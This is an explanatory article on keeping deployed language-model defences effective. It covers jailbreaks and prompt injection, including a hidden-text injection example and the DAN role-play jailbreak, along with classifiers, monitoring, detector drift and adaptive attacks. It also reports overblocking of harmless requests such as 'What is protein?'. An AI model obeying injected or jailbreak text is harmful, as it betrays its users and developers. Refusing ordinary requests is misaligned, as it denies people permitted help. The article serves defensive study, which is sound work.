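# Continuous defence improvement for deployed AI models: reviewing attacks, tracking trends and reporting robustness

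## Why the defences of a deployed model need repeated review

Continuous defence improvement is the recurring work of keeping an AI model's protections effective after its public release. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also work as agents that browse the web, run code or send messages on a user's behalf. Companies protect their models with safeguards, which are measures to keep people from misusing or hijacking them. Attackers share what gets past the safeguards and change their methods when something stops working, so a model that passes its tests on release day may not withstand later attacks. Companies therefore keep collecting new attacks, fixing the weaknesses they find and testing again.

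Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a shop might give its chatbot a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation starts) and tell it to keep those instructions private. A customer who talks the chatbot into reciting them has carried out a harmless jailbreak. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes its own system prompts and does not try to block this kind of jailbreak. Most jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

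In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a restaurant's reviews, and one review contains a line of white text on a white background telling any AI that reads the page to finish with a poem about cheese. If the summary ends with the poem, the injection worked. The same method would do real damage if the hidden line told the agent to forward the user's email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this kind of injection "indirect" and uses "direct" for users who try to override a developer's instructions themselves, which is close to jailbreaking.

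### The layers, and how fast each can change

Developers and researchers have largely stopped believing that training alone can make a model safe to deploy. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a convergence on defence in depth, which combines several safeguards so that each may catch what the others miss. These safeguards differ in strength and in how quickly a company can change them, which can matter just as much once an attack is circulating.

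Safety training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, is usually the slowest layer of defence to change. Retraining can cause unintended changes in a model's behaviour, so the developer has to retest far more than the weakness it set out to fix. Large gains tend to come with new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Adding instructions to the system prompt is an easier way to influence the same behaviour. Anthropic can do this in the middle of a conversation when a user seems to be after spam or malware, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

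A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs during the conversation and blocks harmful ones. Engineers can retrain it without changing the model, so it is much quicker to repair. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives 30 to 40 minutes for making a new classifier and one to two hours for evaluating it. Putting it into production could add days. Anthropic expected that such adjustments would often take one to ten days in total, and allowed weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. Some classifiers also need replacing whenever the model changes. OpenAI, for example, uses several that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) as input, and has to train these separately for each model.

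Offline monitoring means analysing past conversations to find misuse that live checks missed. It happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can use larger and slower detectors because no user is waiting, and it can look across many conversations at once. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then examines the summaries account by account, which reveals misuse that looks innocent one message at a time. Because offline detectors don't delay replies, a company can try out a new one at less risk than a new live classifier.

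Access controls, which govern who may use which version of a model, can have a very large effect. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of the tasks in which OpenAI asked for a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 2.4% under the standard configuration. Changing who belongs to such a group doesn't require training the model, but it does require staff. In 2025, Anthropic was still vetting applicants for exemptions by hand.

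The last layer is account enforcement. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, describes how this works for GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access. Where a customer attaches an identifier to each of its own users, OpenAI can block only the offender instead of the whole organisation. Banning an attacker does not stop somebody else from using the same technique through another account soon afterwards.

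### The review cycle

Work on these layers follows a cycle that begins with collecting attacks. Many come from red teaming, which means attacking one's own system, or a partner's with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. Others come from offline monitoring and from hired firms that watch forums and black markets. Companies also pay outsiders to report attacks. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers.

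Staff then have to confirm that a reported attack works. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full record of each attack so that its own people can reproduce it. Staff also need to find out how much the attacker gained, because a jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. When Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, the answers from successful jailbreaks scored below those of an unguarded model on seven of them. Participants had little reason to keep improving an answer once it passed, so the gap probably overstates how much the jailbreaks reduced answer quality. Staff next group the reports, since a hundred reports may be a hundred wordings of one trick, and a repair aimed at the trick can deal with all of them.

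The team ranks the groups by severity and chooses which layer of defence to fix. Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common severity scale in 2026. The team may ban a persistent abuser, or retrain a classifier if a technique is spreading. It then reruns its regression set, a stored collection of past attacks, to check that old weaknesses have not returned. It also tries new variations of the latest attack and sends harmless requests to see what the fix has broken. The regression set is not enough by itself. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found no material regressions on historical jailbreaks, and systematic variations of known attacks produced no working exploits on its benchmark. However, a search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that needed mitigation.

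Remediation means fixing a confirmed weakness and checking that the fix holds. An updated defence goes live once it meets a required set of test results, called its release gate. The company then tells the public, or at least partners and authorities, what it found and what it changed.

Developers do not expect this cycle of review to end. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, although they had come to require much more effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

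A company can reduce the time during which a working attack is available. In 2025 Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. If each jailbreak takes two days to fix, a new one every ten days would mean that one is available one day in five, and a new one every twenty days would mean one day in ten. Any account of how well a model is defended should therefore cover how quickly jailbreaks are fixed as well as how well the model resists them.

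### How a model weakness differs from a software bug

Software companies have long run cycles of this kind, though Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to discover and patch than a model's. A programmer who confirms an ordinary bug can usually find the faulty line, rewrite it and show with a test that the dangerous input is now harmless. A language model's behaviour, however, comes from billions of numerical weights acting together, and no engineer can point to the few that cause a given jailbreak.

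Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older software attack, but is harder to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) argues that individual attacks are easy to stop once known, but that nobody can block them as a class while data and commands are mixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to reduce the risk and impact of an attack rather than hope to eliminate the problem. CyberScoop quoted its author as saying it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate it.

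A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so a fix may stop one wording of an attack and miss another. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 50 confirmed failures from each of four small open models and applied four repair methods, all of which adjust a model's internal activations while it runs. They paired each failure with 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless prompts that resembled the original in structure or vocabulary. After repair, the models refused between 58.5% and 95.6% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and the method, so even the best repair missed some variants.

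The repairs also made models answer fewer harmless prompts. In the worst case, the share answered fell from 98.8% to 28.4%. Another repair lowered a model's answer rate on harmless prompts by 26 percentage points but lowered its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, by only 0.07 points, so a team that checked only MMLU would have missed the drop. These results come from small models and one family of repair methods, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers from a commercial classifier, but the need to test repairs on harmless prompts still applies.

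Some fixes do work against attacks other than the ones that prompted them. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date. It had a language model write variations on the older half and trained a classifier on those. On the newer half, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that a fix can work against later attacks, at least when they come from the same testing campaign. On one set of difficult biology questions, however, the share of items wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

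Repeated review is needed as much to loosen defences that block legitimate users as to tighten those that miss attacks. After a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model, though the question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August reduced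 such switches on biology queries by about 85% in the company's tests.

All of this assumes that the developer still runs the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run a private copy. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any accompanying monitors, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses found later. The developer can publish a better version, but users can keep running the old one.

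### Counting attacks and false alarms

To tell whether a fix has worked, reviewers need to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. They have to specify which, because the two can differ widely. OpenAI counts both ways for GPT-6 Astra. In its internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the model resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, which leaves an attack success rate of 0.21% per query. For jailbreaks spread over several messages, OpenAI allows the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. If every attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.21%, that is about 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and also repeat themselves,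 so the formula only illustrates how a low success rate per attempt can become a high one per goal.

Evaluating a detector requires two further rates. The true positive rate is the share of attacks it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Both can look excellent even when most alarms are false. For example, if a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 100 true alarms and 1,000 false ones each day.

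| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | about 100 | fewer than 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 1,100 alarms, and only about 9% of them are real. Catching every attack would barely raise that share, because the false alarms come from the very large number of harmless requests. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about half. A second check on flagged messages can have much the same effect. OpenAI's live monitoring takes a similar approach, with a fast classifier that picks out messages on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model that judges whether they are dangerous.

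The traffic in this example is invented, but the 99.7% matches the share that Anthropic blocked in a test of some 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. The rate could be much lower against a technique missing from that test, and detectors generally become less effective as attackers change their techniques. If the detector in the example began to miss half of all attacks, its daily alarms would drop only from about 1,100 to about 1,050, a change that ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide. Somebody therefore has to test the detector against recent attacks to notice the decline.

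## Before 2023: patch schedules, spam filters and ageing malware detectors

Most of this routine is older than language models. Software vendors had to decide when to release fixes and which flaws to fix first. Researchers working on spam, malware and image recognition learned how trained detectors fail when people try to evade them.

### Monthly patches

Until October 2003, Microsoft released security patches (updates that repair a flaw) as they became ready, usually on a Wednesday but on any day if the problem was urgent. After each release, attackers took the patch apart to find the flaw while IT departments hurried to install it. In *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin*, Bekker (2003) reported Microsoft's reasons for switching to monthly releases: customers could plan for the work, test patches properly and install several with only one restart. According to Microsoft's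 *10 years of Update Tuesdays* (2013), patch timing had been the most common customer request. The first monthly release fixed seven flaws. Later ones came on the second Tuesday of the month, now known as Patch Tuesday. A year later, Fisher (2004) found in *Changing Patch Habits With Microsoft* that administrators were using the fixed date to plan their testing.

Under a monthly schedule, a patch finished the day after a release waits a month while the flaw stays open. Microsoft kept the option of patching an especially severe flaw at any time, but the wait matters more when people find flaws faster. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) gives totals of about 570 fixes in July 2026, 620 in August and 972 in September, and attributes the rise to AI tools that search for flaws. *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening* (Harper, 2026) reports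 another record in October. Other vendors have shortened the interval between releases. In May 2026, Oracle added monthly critical patches to its quarterly ones. Android Authority reports that Google is trying two security releases a week for its Chrome browser, because attackers can read a fix in Chrome's public code before users have installed it.

A company that hosts its own AI model avoids much of this trade-off. It can replace a safety classifier on its own servers, so customers install nothing and attackers get no patch to reverse-engineer. Attackers can still probe the new classifier with messages, and the company still needs to test updates before release, since a hasty one can block legitimate work.

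CERT/CC, a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* that a repaired flaw can return when somebody rolls a system back or installs an outdated copy. AI developers keep regression sets for much the same reason.

### Ranking flaws by severity and likelihood

Companies rarely fix all their security flaws. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month, and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. They also found that, of 192,035 published flaws, sensors around the world recorded attempts to exploit only 12,243, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and the end of 2022. A company that could predict which flaws attackers would use could safely fix many of the others later.

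The usual ranking, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10 and doesn't try to predict this. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. An analyst answers set questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and how badly an attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The score most organisations receive is based only on these questions, so it doesn't change when somebody publishes working attack code. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

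The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, and its operators recalculate it daily. The first version used 16 variables to predict exploitation over a year. Security staff found that impractical because they plan around the next round of patches, so the second version switched to 30 days. The third, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, uses 1,477 variables, including the vendor, the flaw's age and whether attack code is public. They estimate that patching critical flaws by EPSS ranking can take an eighth of the work of a comparable CVSS strategy. The fifth version came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, written by a team that helped create the system, reports a 23% improvement over the fourth.

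A third source, the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA set it up under its 2021 directive to federal agencies, *BOD 22-01*, and gave each entry a deadline for fixing the flaw. For example, CISA listed Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, on 10 December 2021 and gave agencies until 24 December to fix it, according to GCVE, a public database of flaws.

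These systems often disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on 600 flaws from four months of Patch Tuesdays and found very low agreement, even about which flaws belonged at the top of the list. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before they were added, while CVSS tended to rate such flaws as more severe.

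This result is less damaging to EPSS than it looks. Most flaws are never exploited, so one with a 10% chance of exploitation in the next month may belong near the top of the list. A team that patched flaws in order of score might act in time, while one that waited for a score of 50% would usually be too late. The study does show that a low EPSS score is a weak reason to ignore a severe flaw.

### One insulin pump, two methods

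Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The analyst answers a short series of questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next regular update. A Medtronic insulin pump shows how much the choice of method can matter. According to the flaw's record in GCVE (2018), an attacker within radio range could record the remote control's signals and replay them to deliver insulin if the user had switched on two optional settings.

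The CVSS score adds two parts, the attack's impact and how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The attack has a high impact on integrity, worth 0.56, and none on confidentiality or availability, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The second part is 8.22 multiplied by 0.62 because the attacker must be nearby, by 0.44 because the attack is complex, and twice by 0.85 because it needs neither a login nor any action by the user. The result is about 1.62. The total is 5.22, which CVSS rounds up to 5.3, a medium score that does not account for the device being attached to a patient.

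CERT/CC's *Worked Example* applies SSVC to the same flaw for a fictional hospital. The analyst finds no published attack code, but replaying recorded traffic is a well-known method, so the flaw counts as having a proof of concept. Exposure is small because an attacker would nearly always have to be close to the patient. However, a pump that delivers unwanted insulin would cause one of the hospital's essential functions to fail. It could also kill a patient within hours, although emergency care could plausibly prevent this, so the analyst rates the safety impact "hazardous". The resulting decision is "out-of-cycle", which means the hospital should act before its usual round of updates.

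EPSS adds little urgency, as it put the probability of exploitation at only 0.7% on 11 November 2026. That estimate may well be accurate, but the hospital could still be right to act quickly, because even a small chance of a death may be unacceptable. As a remedy, Medtronic told users to switch off the remote option, stop using the remote controls and return them.

A decision tree's outcome depends on which questions its designers choose. CISA's guide to SSVC (CISA, 2022) included a question about harm to the public. In June 2026 the agency issued a directive, announced in CISA (2026), that uses four other questions to set deadlines for federal agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that it replaced the 2021 directive and an earlier one. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations of answers, five of which appear here.

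| In the catalogue of exploited flaws? | Reachable from public networks? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

The second and third rows differ only in whether outsiders can reach the system, so an agency can gain time by disconnecting it from the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out. A single score would not show that option. If the pump flaw is not in the catalogue and an analyst answers "no" to exposure and automation and "partial" to control, the flaw falls in the first row and can wait for the next upgrade. The fictional hospital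 reached the opposite conclusion because its tree included the patient's safety.

Teams that review jailbreaks can likewise distinguish how much harm an attack could do, how likely it is and whether somebody is already using it. A catalogue like CISA's would be harder for them to build. Each of CISA's entries refers to a numbered flaw in particular software, but jailbreak reviewers have to decide for themselves which reports describe the same jailbreak, and a single jailbreak may work on models from several companies.

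### Spam filters as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when a detector that learns from examples faces an opponent who changes the examples. They observed that people usually responded to a failing filter by rebuilding it by hand, again and again, and they modelled the contest as a game to automate part of that work.

Their filter used naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up evidence from a message's features, such as its words. Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. "Free" might raise the total and "seminar" might lower it, and the filter blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer knows all this and looks for the easiest changes that will bring a message's total under the threshold.

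Suppose a spam message scores 5 and the filter's threshold is 3. Adding either "seminar" or "attached" lowers the score by 1.2 and costs the spammer 1. Misspelling the product's name lowers it by 2.5 but costs 3, because some buyers will no longer understand the offer. The spammer adds both words, which brings the score down to 2.6 for a total cost of 2, and sends the message if the expected profit exceeds 2.

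The filter's designer can calculate this too. For each incoming message *x′*, the improved filter estimates how often spammers would send it by adding up the probabilities of all the original messages *x* that they would turn into it:

P(*x′* | sent by spammer) = Σ P(*x* | spam)

It then compares the sum with how often *x′* occurs in legitimate mail. A message that contains "seminar" and "attached" and scores just below the threshold becomes more suspicious, because a spammer would have good reason to write it. In tests on two email collections, with spammers who added innocent words or substituted synonyms, this filter performed far better than the ordinary one.

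The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and it stops after the filter's reply. Real spammers would see their messages bounce and change them again. Developers of language models cannot reproduce the calculation, since nobody can list every possible rewording of a request and assign a cost to each. They can still apply its underlying point that new attacks depend partly on the current defence. For example, training a classifier on recent jailbreaks changes which jailbreaks people try next.

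### Malware detectors tested in time order

Researchers can miss this problem because of how they test. By the late 2010s, published detectors of Android malware had F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, or the true positive rate. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect detector scores 1. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued in *TESSERACT* (2019) that many such scores came from unrealistic tests.

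A common method was to shuffle all the apps, train the detector on some and test it on the rest. Malware authors release many variants of one program, so shuffling tends to split them between the two groups. Worse, a detector tested on an app from January may have trained on its successor from June. It then looks good at recognising new malware because it trained on later apps, which would not be available to a detector in use.

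If the malicious apps come from one period and the harmless ones from another, the detector may also simply learn to recognise older versions of Android. A test in which half the apps are malicious overstates a detector's precision, because in practice malware is rarer and false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms.

*TESSERACT* therefore sets three conditions for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same periods, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. The researchers applied these conditions to around 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained detectors on the first year and tested them month by month on the next two. One well-known detector, Drebin, had an F1 score of about 0.9 when they shuffled the apps, but averaged roughly 0.6 in the monthly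 tests over two years.

The area under time summarises a detector's performance over time in a single number. It averages each pair of neighbouring monthly scores and then averages the results. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would give (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 2, or 0.7. This makes detectors easy to compare, but deciding when to retrain still requires the monthly scores, because a detector that scored 0.7 every month would get the same result without declining.

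Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured a similar decline and tried to slow it. A detector trained on one year of apps fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Retraining on every new app would require people to label them all, so the researchers looked for the few most worth labelling. They trained a neural network to place similar apps close together, with members of the same malware family closest. Each month their system selected the new apps that were hardest to place and retrained after people had labelled them. Compared with the best earlier method, theirs reduced the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%.

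Testing in time order can be applied directly to language models. Anthropic followed the same principle when it tested with older and newer red-teaming prompts, and researchers have since used it to measure how fast jailbreaks change. However, the rate at which malware detectors decline does not carry over to language models, because a jailbreak can spread through a forum in an afternoon, and a change of model can make an old jailbreak useless or make it work again.

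### Image classifiers and attacks fitted to the defence

Testing a detector on data in time order still doesn't show how it will cope with an attacker who studies it. Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. An attacker usually makes one by calculating the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer, and then changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

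Many proposed defences made the gradient useless, for instance by reducing the image to a few levels of brightness or by altering it at random before classification. Standard attacks failed, so the defences seemed to work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect. Altered images that fooled the classifier still existed, and the attacker only needed another way to find them. To calculate the direction of attack, the researchers substituted a smooth approximation where a defence had no usable gradient and averaged over many runs where it used randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

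Both remaining defences used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The better known one was as robust as its developers had reported, but it still labelled only about 47% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

Researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences, most of whose developers had tried to test them this way. The team got past all thirteen. They had chosen the defences to illustrate a variety of approaches, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that developers could try adaptive attacks and still miss ones that worked. No single attack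 worked on every defence, so the team had to study each one, find the part it depended on and design an attack against that part. These attacks were often simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

Probably the most important lesson for language models is that a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adjust to it. Since 2025, researchers have repeated the exercise on language model defences, with similar results. In most image research, the attacker could change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, and an attack succeeded if the label was wrong. Someone attacking a chatbot, by contrast, can write anything, and a person or another model has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

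Companies that run chatbots also have a chance to notice attackers and close their accounts, because most attackers cannot see a hosted model's weights and have to send it messages. The image researchers' defences lacked this advantage, since Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the classifier and could run it privately any number of times.

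## Jailbreaks that changed through 2023, and how often a detector must be retrained

Testing a jailbreak detector in time order, as the malware researchers did with apps, requires jailbreaks with known dates. Many are available from ChatGPT's first year, when people posted jailbreaks on public sites, voted on them and argued in the comments about which ones still worked. Researchers have used these records to measure drift, the change over time in the attacks or ordinary requests a system receives, and to work out how often a detector needs retraining.

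### Where jailbreaks appeared and who used them

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, used a system they called JailbreakHub to collect and analyse 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, mainly Reddit forums, Discord chat groups and prompt-sharing websites. Users there had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. The paper is named after the best-known jailbreak, DAN for short, which tells ChatGPT to play a character who does not have to follow OpenAI's rules.

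Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, though 28 continued for more than 100 days. New jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023, however, the websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, so anyone monitoring only Reddit and Discord would have missed most of them. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms.

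To find out which jailbreaks were versions of the same idea, the researchers counted the character changes needed to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked the similar ones and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average, while the larger ones lasted 208 days. The original DAN group stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had learned to block it.

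In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people used jailbreaks and whether they worked, which posts don't show. They offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and searched them for seven well-known jailbreaks. DAN appeared 2,337 times and worked 15.8% of the time, while JailMommy appeared 274 times and worked 71.2% of the time. That is roughly 370 successes for DAN and 195 for JailMommy, although DAN was used more than eight times as often.

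Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful whenever either of two automatic classifiers flagged the reply as toxic. The classifiers often disagreed. One flagged 8.1% of user messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. According to one classifier, nearly nine in ten toxic user messages were sexual. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing these jailbreaks, but they are little help in judging whether any of them would have extracted, for example, instructions for a weapon.

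### Turning votes into simulated attacks

The third record comes from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted jailbreaks up or down. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) combined it with the other two collections to make a test set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. Privacy restrictions ruled out testing on a provider's own traffic, so the paper used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people were using each day.

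They began with 188 archived copies of the site, which contained 76 suitable jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they took the net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and assumed they changed steadily between copies. A jailbreak entered the simulation on the day it received its largest number of net votes, which the researchers treated as the day it went viral. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day, with each draw equally likely to simulate a novice or an experienced user. Novices choose well-known jailbreaks, so their chance of picking one is proportional to its net votes, *v*. Experienced users follow trends, so their chance is proportional to the rate at which the votes are growing, d*v*/d*t*. Negative values count as zero.

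Suppose the site lists an old jailbreak with 60 votes that has stopped gaining any, another with 30 votes that gains 1 a day, and a new one with 10 votes that gains 4 a day. Novices would pick the three 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, in that order, and experienced users 0%, 20% and 80%. Averaging the two groups gives 30%, 25% and 45%, so the new jailbreak makes up nearly half of the day's attacks with a tenth of the votes.

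This process supplied 3,000 jailbreaks. The other 900 or so came from JailbreakHub, but the researchers found most of its existing labels unusable for training a detector. After duplicates were removed, only about a third of the 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks could be used with any harmful request. Many of the rest were long role-play scenarios written to obtain one explicit story. The researchers paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

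The harmless prompts came from WildChat, which also contains jailbreaks. To find them, the team had Mistral, a small open model, answer every prompt. They then read the 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic answers and found 54 jailbreaks.

### A detector that labels its own training data

The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data, using a small open model from Meta, and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This decline was mild compared with that of the malware detector, which lost almost a quarter of its F1 score in six months, but attacks still got through about 27 times as often as at the start.

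Having people label all of each week's new prompts for retraining would cost a large service far too much, so the team tried self-labelling. Each week, the current detector labels the new prompts as attacks or harmless. The team treats these labels as correct, adds the prompts to the training data, and trains a new detector on everything collected so far.

A detector can learn from its own labels when new jailbreaks borrow heavily from old ones. If it recognises a new version of DAN by its familiar opening, retraining also teaches it the unfamiliar ending, which may be all that the next version keeps. If it misses a jailbreak, however, retraining teaches it that the jailbreak is harmless. Self-labelling therefore needs a detector that is accurate to begin with and attacks that change little between retrainings.

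Both conditions held when the detector started with a full month of human labels. Over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 99.7% of attacks, matching one retrained weekly on human labels. The fixed detector caught 95.8%. The results were different when the detector started with only a week of human labels.

| Retraining on the detector's own labels | Started with a month of human labels | Started with a week of human labels |
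|---|---|---|
| Never | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Weekly | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | not reported | 95.5% |

Each figure is a true positive rate. The month-of-labels column covers only the last month of data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The week-of-labels column covers the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.3%, because the self-labelled detector could not reach 0.1%. Figures are therefore comparable only within a column.

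Monthly retraining did as well as weekly when the detector had a good starting set of labels, but with a poor starting set, retraining every two months brought no improvement. With the poor set and a looser false positive rate of 1%, retraining on the detector's own labels made it worse. The fixed detector caught 98.0% of attacks, against 97.5% with weekly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months. When people labelled all the later prompts, the detector that started with a week of labels caught at least 99.6% at every interval, so the long interval was a problem mainly because the detector's own labels were unreliable. A team with little money for labelling would probably do better to spend it on a good starting set than on retraining more often.

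The researchers ran the main comparison ten times, and the fixed detector's result was uncertain by about two percentage points in either direction. They ran the other experiments only once each, so the difference between 95.5% and 95.6% is too small to interpret, and the harm at the 1% rate could be partly chance. Given a month of labels, the advantage of weekly self-labelling over no retraining is well outside the two-point range.

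Attempts to retrain with fewer resources mostly backfired. When the team kept only the half of the new prompts that the detector was least sure about, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed detector's. Keeping only a tenth lowered it to 96.8%. In the malware research, the hardest cases were the most valuable to add, but people labelled them. When a detector labels its own hardest cases, it trains on the labels most likely to be wrong. A smaller model also gained only about one point from self-labelling, though it reached 99.7% with human labels.

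These results suggest that monthly retraining would have been enough for the widely shared jailbreaks of 2023, provided the detector worked well at the start. They don't establish a schedule for other years or kinds of attack. Some later tools let the operator set the schedule. For example, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for new jailbreak data and research at an interval the user sets, such as weekly or monthly.

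### Testing what a suspect prompt can unlock

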